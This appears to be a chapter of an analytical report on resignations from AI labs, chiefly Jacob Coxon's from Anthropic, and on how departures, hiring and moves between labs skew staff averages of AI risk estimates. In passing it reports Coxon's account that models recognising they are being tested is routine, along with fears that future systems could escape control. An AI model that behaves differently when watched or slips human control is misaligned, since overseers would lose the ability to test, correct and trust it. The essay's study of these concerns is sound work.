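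Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to classify. He had joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team, which studied how to prevent misuse. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He also wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. He planned to move back to Britain, write, and study poetry.

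His complaint about values could be a criticism of Anthropic's leaders or of how people generally behave at work, and he gave no examples that would show which he meant. His view of the world was dark, but AI was only one part of it, and someone who fears several crises at once may not rate the risk from AI any higher than his colleagues do. Counting him as an insider who quit because he thought AI might kill everyone would therefore be a mistake.

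Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared it would eventually exploit what users confide to the chatbot, a serious worry but one unrelated to extinction. Other senior people have left for ordinary professional reasons. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in September 2024 that she wanted time for her own exploration, and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun, who had always thought the danger tiny, left Meta to work on a kind of AI other than language models. Journalists focus on people who leave with a warning, so the public hears about few of the unworried people who leave.

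### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years making models more capable. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo (2026). CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. On 8 September he announced in seven posts that he had resigned because neither company was acting responsibly.

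Accounts differ on how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, but TechSpot (2026) dates the move to July, which would make it about two. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer has a point about Anthropic, since even four months is a short time to judge a company. But his objection hardly applies to Coxon's claims about the speed of progress, which Coxon had watched while working on pretraining since 2023.

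By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares that with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, and attributes the difference to Anthropic staff who publicly confirmed what Coxon had said. A Wall Street Journal exclusive published 18 minutes before the thread probably helped too. Some critics took the timing as a sign of a coordinated campaign, though people who want to be heard often talk to a newspaper first. Neither the size of the audience nor any planning has much bearing on whether Coxon is right.

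Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) ran under a headline about alarm "at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", though he had worked at two labs. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, quotes him as saying that no single breakthrough changed his mind. He had concluded that things are speeding up and that "they're not under control".

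Most of the evidence he gave TIME about speed and control was public. He illustrated speed with OpenAI's use of about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. He feared that if AI research progressed the same way, each advance would speed up the next. His example for control was the break-in at Hugging Face.

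Coxon had also seen things that most outsiders hadn't. He told Axios that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Labs publish such findings, but reading about this behaviour once in a system card is different from seeing it every day. He told TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. Daily exposure may have made a danger he already knew about feel real, even if he learned nothing secret.

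In his posts, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He told TIME that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes.

Coxon did the same kind of work at both companies, so his role stays the same in the comparison. He describes a difference between the companies and doesn't divide either staff into frightened safety researchers and relaxed engineers. But he also said that leaks had made OpenAI more guarded, which made candid discussion difficult and executives' real views hard to know. If colleagues there kept their fears to themselves, he would have underestimated how many were afraid, so part of the contrast may come from how freely people talk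 at each company.

*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. He said he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would force it to later. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped people there justify pushing ahead. He also said that current models do not threaten civilisation.

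Coxon thought that systems likely to arrive in the next couple of years could escape control, and that no private company should decide by itself to build them. Unlike Leike, he didn't say that he lacked resources, and he didn't accuse Anthropic's leaders of deceiving anyone. His complaint was closest to Adler's, though Adler, unlike Coxon, had a safety job.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and critic of effective altruism, argues that the press got Coxon's story backwards. In his account, Coxon was already convinced of AI's dangers when he joined the labs, went in to change them, and timed his departure. Goertzel says that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology, and in 2022 won a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme for people interested in the long-term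 future.

Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is online gossip, and a scholarship is better evidence of Coxon's interests than of how worried he was. If the story is right, selection would explain why Coxon was worried, but the usual account of selection, in which worried people take the safety jobs, would wrongly predict that he worked in safety. Selection also wouldn't explain the timing, because he trained models for three years before he quit. Coxon told TIME that he definitely regrets that work, and that the world looked very different when he began. A person who had planned all along to denounce the labs could say the same, though the summer of 2026 gave even someone who had long been worried new reasons to leave.

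Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value under the temporary ban on capability improvements that he has suggested. His warning is therefore hard to explain as a way to make money. But he does hope to find work explaining to the public what is coming, as Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project does, and a reputation for alarm would be useful in that work.

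If worry mostly followed role, Coxon should have been one of the calmer people at either company. But a group of several hundred model trainers whose average estimate was 2% might well include a few at 30%. His resignation shows that three years of pretraining work doesn't reliably reassure people, but not how the average pretraining researcher feels. He says he discussed the decision with many colleagues before he left and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks, though he may have chosen to confide in colleagues who were likely to agree.

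### From resignations to what insiders know

Axios ended its report on Coxon's shares by calling him one of several people who had seen AI's peak capabilities up close and were warning that what they saw could end humanity. Many readers drew the same conclusion from the departures of 2024. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The people who resigned knew more about frontier AI than outsiders do.
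2. They resigned because what they knew convinced them that it was dangerous.
3. Resigning cost them a lot, so they meant it.
4. Insiders therefore know that AI is dangerous.

The staff who left did broadly know more than outsiders, but what they knew varied. Leike and Sutskever ran research on the newest models. Brundage, Campbell and Kokotajlo worked on policy and governance, and probably learned more about how the company makes decisions than about what goes on inside a model. Nobody at any lab has observed a superintelligence, so insiders' views about it rest on arguments and extrapolation, which outsiders can also check.

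The second premise is the weakest. One of the eight people who left OpenAI gave the danger as the main reason. Coxon also gave it as his main reason, but he said most of what influenced him was in the news.

What people gave up by leaving is better evidence of their sincerity in some cases than in others. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. Leike had a new job within two weeks, and Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within four months. Axios notes that researchers who had resigned from Google over safety left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Sincere people can also be wrong, and LeCun was presumably sincere as well.

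The conclusion also leaves out everyone who stayed. Jakub Pachocki knew at least as much about OpenAI's models as anyone who quit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that, the day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for rapid progress in AI. He kept his job, as did Evan Hubinger, who endorsed Coxon's warning. Dario Amodei continued to run Anthropic after telling CNN, in a remark that paddo quotes, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

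These people agree that AI is dangerous, but their cases show that the decision to leave depends on much more than a risk estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes Coxon and Hubinger as facing the same reasoning, that a less careful rival will win if their lab stops. Hubinger accepted this as a reason to stay, but Coxon did not. In a broadcast that Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* transcribes, Coxon says that the fear felt by those who stayed is completely genuine, as are their requests for regulation. He told TIME that many stayed out of a kind of fatalism, feeling that the race would happen anyway and that they could at least make their own work safe.

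Amodei and Coxon may still disagree about risk, so paddo goes too far in saying that Amodei's reply proves the disagreement "was never about the danger" and is really about who stays in charge. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wants to slow the pace without halting training. They may differ over how much danger each further year of training adds, or over how much worse the world would be if Anthropic fell behind. Saying "I agree with Jacob" doesn't commit Amodei to a specific probability, and the closest Coxon came to giving one when speaking to TIME was "a decent chance".

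Staying is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the risk is low. Ruth stays because she puts the risk at 1%, but a colleague may put it at 30% and stay because he thinks a replacement would be less careful.

News of a resignation also carries little information because the public doesn't choose in advance which employee to watch. Suppose 1,000 people at a lab have seen the inside evidence. If it were alarming, 4% of them would resign in public over the next two years. If it weren't, 1% would still do so, because some people will be very worried whatever they see. If an outsider picks one employee in advance and that person resigns, the likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise a 10% suspicion that the evidence is alarming to about 31%. But the public hears only that somebody has resigned, which is almost certain to happen in both cases, with about 40 resignations expected in one and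 10 in the other. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1.

A departing researcher's specific claims are more useful than the departure itself, because others can check them. When Leike said that his team couldn't get enough computing power, reporters asked other people on the team about it. Investigators could similarly check a claim that a particular test had failed, or that managers had overruled a particular safety decision. Confidentiality agreements, like the one that still bound Kokotajlo, make such claims about the models rare.

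## How departures change the opinion of those who remain

When a worried employee resigns, the average risk estimate at the lab falls even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose ten staff put the risk at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, an average of 13.6%. If the two most worried people leave, the average among the other eight is 7%. Someone who surveyed the lab before and after would find that the average had almost halved, and might conclude that the staff had seen something reassuring.

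Departures can also widen or narrow the gap between safety and capabilities staff. If five of the ten work on capabilities and put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 5 and 30%, while the five safety staff put it at 3, 10, 10, 20 and 50%, the averages are 8.6% and 18.6%, a gap of 10 points. The gap shrinks to about 2 points if only the safety researcher at 50% leaves, and grows to about 15 if only the engineer at 30% leaves. So the two groups look more alike when a frightened alignment researcher like Jan Leike resigns, and more different when a frightened model trainer like Jacob Coxon does.

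The people who stay may then change their minds too. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo says that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. Suppose each of the eight remaining staff moves a quarter of the way towards their new average of 7%. The average would stay the same, so the staff would look as calm as they did just after the departures, but they would also look more united. The most worried person would drop from 20% to about 17%, and the least worried would rise from 1% to 2.5%.

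A resignation could also alarm the colleagues left behind. They know the person and can ask for the reasons, so the resignation gives them better evidence than it gives the public.

### Moves between labs

People who leave one lab often join another, and a single move can lower the average risk estimate at both. For example, lab A might have four staff who put the risk at 2, 5, 12 and 21%, an average of 10%, while lab B has two who put it at 30 and 40%, an average of 35%. If the person at 21% moves from A to B, the average at A falls to 6.3% because its most worried member has left, and the average at B falls to 30.3% because the newcomer is less worried than anyone there. The average across all six people is still 18.3%.

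Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke credited to the comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. It happens whenever the person who moves falls between the averages of the two groups.

Many people have made moves that could have this effect. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from the research firm Zeki Data. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

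If Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's, as Coxon's account suggests, these moves may have lowered the average level of worry at both companies without changing anyone's opinion. But nobody has published either average, and many people moved for reasons unrelated to risk. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet listed. An engineer who moves for the shares could hold any view of the danger. If such people are less worried than the average at both labs, they raise the average level of worry at the lab they leave and lower it at the one they join.

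### OpenAI's staff after the letter of November 2023

The best data on who leaves a lab come from the letter that OpenAI's staff wrote after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that they threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and the former president, Greg Brockman. The first leaked copy had 505 names and the last had 702, out of about 770 employees. Press reports later put the number of signatories at 737. The leaks gave outsiders a nearly complete staff list to compare with later departures.

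A forum user called orthonormal made that comparison for a prediction market, *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*. Traders bet on how many of the staff missing from the first copy would still be at OpenAI a year later. By late September 2024, orthonormal had found 56 departures.

| Group | Staff | Known departures | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first leaked copy | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
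| Added by the last leaked copy | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not on the last leaked copy | About 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

People who hadn't signed by the last leak left at about five times the rate of those who had. The difference of 23 points is about four times the typical chance error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference between the early and later signers is under 2 points and could easily be due to chance. The sign-up document also crashed, so some people who wanted to sign at once had to wait.

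Eleven of the 19 non-signers who left, including Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had worked on or close to the Superalignment team. Another eight people with similar ties, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, had signed the letter and left anyway. People connected with this small team made up about a third of all known departures.

The figures for signers are probably about right. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reports that a separate check by Live Data Technologies found that 41 of the 702 signers had left by September 2024, compared with the 37 Orthonormal had found.

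The figure for non-signers is less certain because nobody has a list of them. Orthonormal got 68 by subtracting 702 from a reported headcount of 770, but couldn't confirm the headcount. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* also gives 770. If the true number was 800, there were 98 non-signers and 19% of them left, still more than three times the rate among signers. Another forum user doubted that two of the 19 had been full-time employees. Without those two, the rate among 68 non-signers is 25%.

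The tally may also have captured departures from safety work more completely than other departures. Kokotajlo supplied the names of seven safety researchers whom orthonormal had missed, and four of them were non-signers. No former colleague was keeping a similar count of non-signers who quietly left other jobs, such as accounting. The true number of non-signers who left could therefore be higher than 19, with a smaller proportion from safety than the tally shows.

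Length of service could explain part of the difference too. Pasricha's figures imply that at least half the staff had joined within the previous nine months. If recent hires were more willing to sign and less likely to leave, non-signers would have left at a higher rate even if the board played no part in anyone's decision to leave.

### What not signing says about someone's views

Safety researchers were slow to sign even before the departures began. Another forum user looked up the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on automated interpretability, which means using one model to try to explain the parts of another. One had already left the company, and five of the other nine were on the last leaked copy, compared with about 90% of all staff. If each of the nine had an independent 90% chance of signing, five or fewer would sign less than 1% of the time. That calculation overstates the case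 somewhat, because people picked this paper after noticing that its authors were missing, and close colleagues may have decided together.

But the letter was about who should run OpenAI, and an employee could want Altman back and still think AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone. Leike did not sign, but he publicly called on the board to resign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner didn't sign either, though he agreed that the board should go, and he reported pressure to sign. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was among the first 505 signers.

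Others may have missed the letter for ordinary reasons. One commenter on the prediction market pointed out that the first people signed late at night. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who wasn't on the list, left in February 2024 and denied that he did so because of any "particular event, issue or drama". Some worried people who didn't sign stayed. Leo Gao, one of the interpretability authors missing from the last copy of the letter, was still at OpenAI in 2026.

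The tally shows that OpenAI lost a large share of the people who had held back from supporting Altman, many of them in safety research. This is only indirect evidence that the company lost the staff most worried about risk.

The market was on what share of the 265 people missing from the first copy of the letter would still work at OpenAI on 22 November 2024. By September, at least 32 of them (12%) had left, and orthonormal expected the answer to be "at least 80%". The market later closed for a final count. The September breakdown is more informative than the final answer could be, because the market's answers were in bands 20 percentage points wide and combined non-signers with later signers, who rarely left.

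### The share of safety staff who left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI four months earlier, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but Goldman also names eight of the people who had gone. In the reply she quotes, OpenAI defends its safety record but doesn't offer another figure.

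A loss of 14 out of 30 is 47%, while about 7% of OpenAI's whole staff had left by the following month, according to the forum tally. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions of their groups, but safety researchers appear to have left at several times the rate of their colleagues.

A research team can lose nearly half its members for reasons other than fear. Nolan reports that 13 of AlphaFold2's 29 authors (45%) have left DeepMind, which built the system to predict the shapes of proteins. Those departures were spread over about five years, though, while OpenAI lost its safety researchers within months.

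Such a loss hardly changes a company's average estimate of the risk. If OpenAI's 770 staff had put the risk at 5% on average and the 14 leavers at 30%, the departures would have lowered the company's average only to about 4.5%. But if the 16 who stayed averaged 20%, the average among safety researchers would have fallen from almost 25% to 20%. The gap between them and other staff would have shrunk by almost 5 points, which would barely show in a survey that didn't compare roles.

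### Hiring since 2024

New recruits can change a lab's average opinion of risk much more than departures do. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI had 1,700 employees by autumn 2024. At most 714 of the 770 people who worked there during the board crisis remained, so at least 58% of the staff had joined since.

The table shows three kinds of data on the labs. SignalFire measured the share of hires still there after two years. Zeki counted how many researchers and engineers arrived for each one who left, and estimated how fast their numbers had grown each year since 2022.

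| Company | Hires still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic's lead in retention is based on few people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, its 80% retention rate refers to people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and Pasricha reports that the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. The typical chance error for a group of that size is about 4 points, so Anthropic's 2-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because the companies are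 small and young.

SignalFire's figure for OpenAI looks much worse than the 6% of signers who left in ten months, but both can be right. SignalFire counts anyone who joined in 2021 and quit before November 2023 as a loss, but those people never had a chance to sign the letter. The letter therefore lists only people who had stayed until then, and leaves out any frightened staff who had already gone to Anthropic.

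Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety staff from capabilities staff or records anyone's opinion of the risk. But the rate of hiring alone shows that departures might account for little of a change in a lab's average opinion. Suppose a lab has 100 staff, with an average risk estimate of 20%. Five people with estimates of 40% leave, and the lab hires 22 people for each of them, with an average estimate of 8%. The departures lower the lab's average to about 19%, and the 110 recruits lower it to about 13%.

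The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that median employee tenure at Anthropic was about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Kedrosky inferred this from the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not published a figure. If the estimate is close, half the staff arrived in 2026, and a survey of staff opinion would largely reflect whom the company has been hiring.

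Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing says the company needs people "who share our mission" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Managers who take that seriously may keep choosing recruits who worry about AI. They may also prefer recruits who think building AI carefully is the best response to the danger, and such people could be very worried and still unlikely to quit.

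OpenAI has also hired worried people since 2024. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 describe their careers. Tomek Korbak previously worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misalignment. OpenAI had therefore replaced at least some of the expertise it lost.

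OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in 2026, but that count includes people who work on everyday misuse, so it isn't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's earlier figure of 30. Dismissing three of the 200 can hardly change the group's average belief.

### When the unworried leave

At a cautious lab, departures could instead raise the average estimate of risk among those who remain. An engineer like Ruth, who puts the risk at 1%, might lose patience with a company that holds back finished models and leave for a faster rival. If the two least worried of the ten staff leave, the average estimate rises from 13.6% to 16.6%.

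The mean changes less than half as much when the two least worried people leave as when the two most worried people leave. Risk estimates can't go below zero, so the lowest ones are never far from the mean, while a few high ones can be well above it. The median moves by the same amount in both cases, falling from 7.5% to 5% without the two most worried people and rising to 10% without the two least worried. This is a good reason to publish the median alongside the mean.

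A move between labs can also raise the average at both. If the person who puts the risk at 30% leaves lab B for lab A, the average rises from 10% to 14% at A and from 35% to 40% at B. Both staffs seem more worried, though again nobody has learned anything.

There is little evidence about how often unworried people leave cautious labs. By SignalFire's count, a fifth of Anthropic's early hires left within two years, and some engineers moved from there to OpenAI. But an engineer who leaves because the safety rules are tedious has little reason to explain this publicly. If many such people have left Anthropic, their departures could help explain Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more worried.

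### Correcting for the people who left

The crudest correction for departures needs no new data. A researcher can calculate the original group's average twice, first assuming that every leaver put the risk at 0%, then assuming that every leaver put it at 100%. The original group's true average must lie between the two results, provided that those who stayed haven't changed their minds.

The average risk estimate among staff who remain can be a useful guide to the average before departures when the group is a whole company. About 7% of OpenAI's staff are known to have left in the ten months after the letter. If the rest gave an average estimate of 5%, the original average was between 4.6% and 11.9%. The same calculation is nearly useless for the safety researchers, because so many of them left. If the 16 who remained averaged 20%, the original 30 could have averaged anything from 11% to 57%.

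Two assumptions would narrow the range. If the leavers were at least as worried as those who stayed, the lower limit rises to 20%. If none of them put the risk above 70%, Kokotajlo's own figure for a catastrophe, the upper limit falls to 43%. Both assumptions are plausible, but a sceptic could reject either, and even with both, the range is 23 points, which is wider than most gaps anyone would want to measure.

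It would be better for an outside organisation to ask everyone who leaves for an estimate in their last week, before a new employer or new friends influence the answer. Some would refuse, but replies from only some of the leavers still help. Suppose that only one of the two people who left the group of ten replies, with an estimate of 30%. Counting that reply twice, to stand in for the missing one, gives an average of 11.6%. That is much closer to the full group's average of 13.6% than the 7% average without the leavers.

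New York Magazine spoke to eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), they had known about the dangers before they joined and had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If that is typical, departures remove many of the people who joined the labs because they were worried about risk. But eight people who agreed to talk to a magazine are too small and self-selected a sample to show that it is.

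Researchers would learn most by questioning new hires on arrival and again two years later, including those who have left by then. Suppose a lab hires 100 people whose average estimate of the risk on arrival is 12%. After two years 67 remain, the same share as at OpenAI, and their average is 9%. If those 67 averaged 8% when they arrived, their estimate has risen by 1 point, and the lab's average fell because the 33 who left had arrived at about 20%. Without the answers given on arrival, researchers could wrongly conclude that working at the lab had reassured people.
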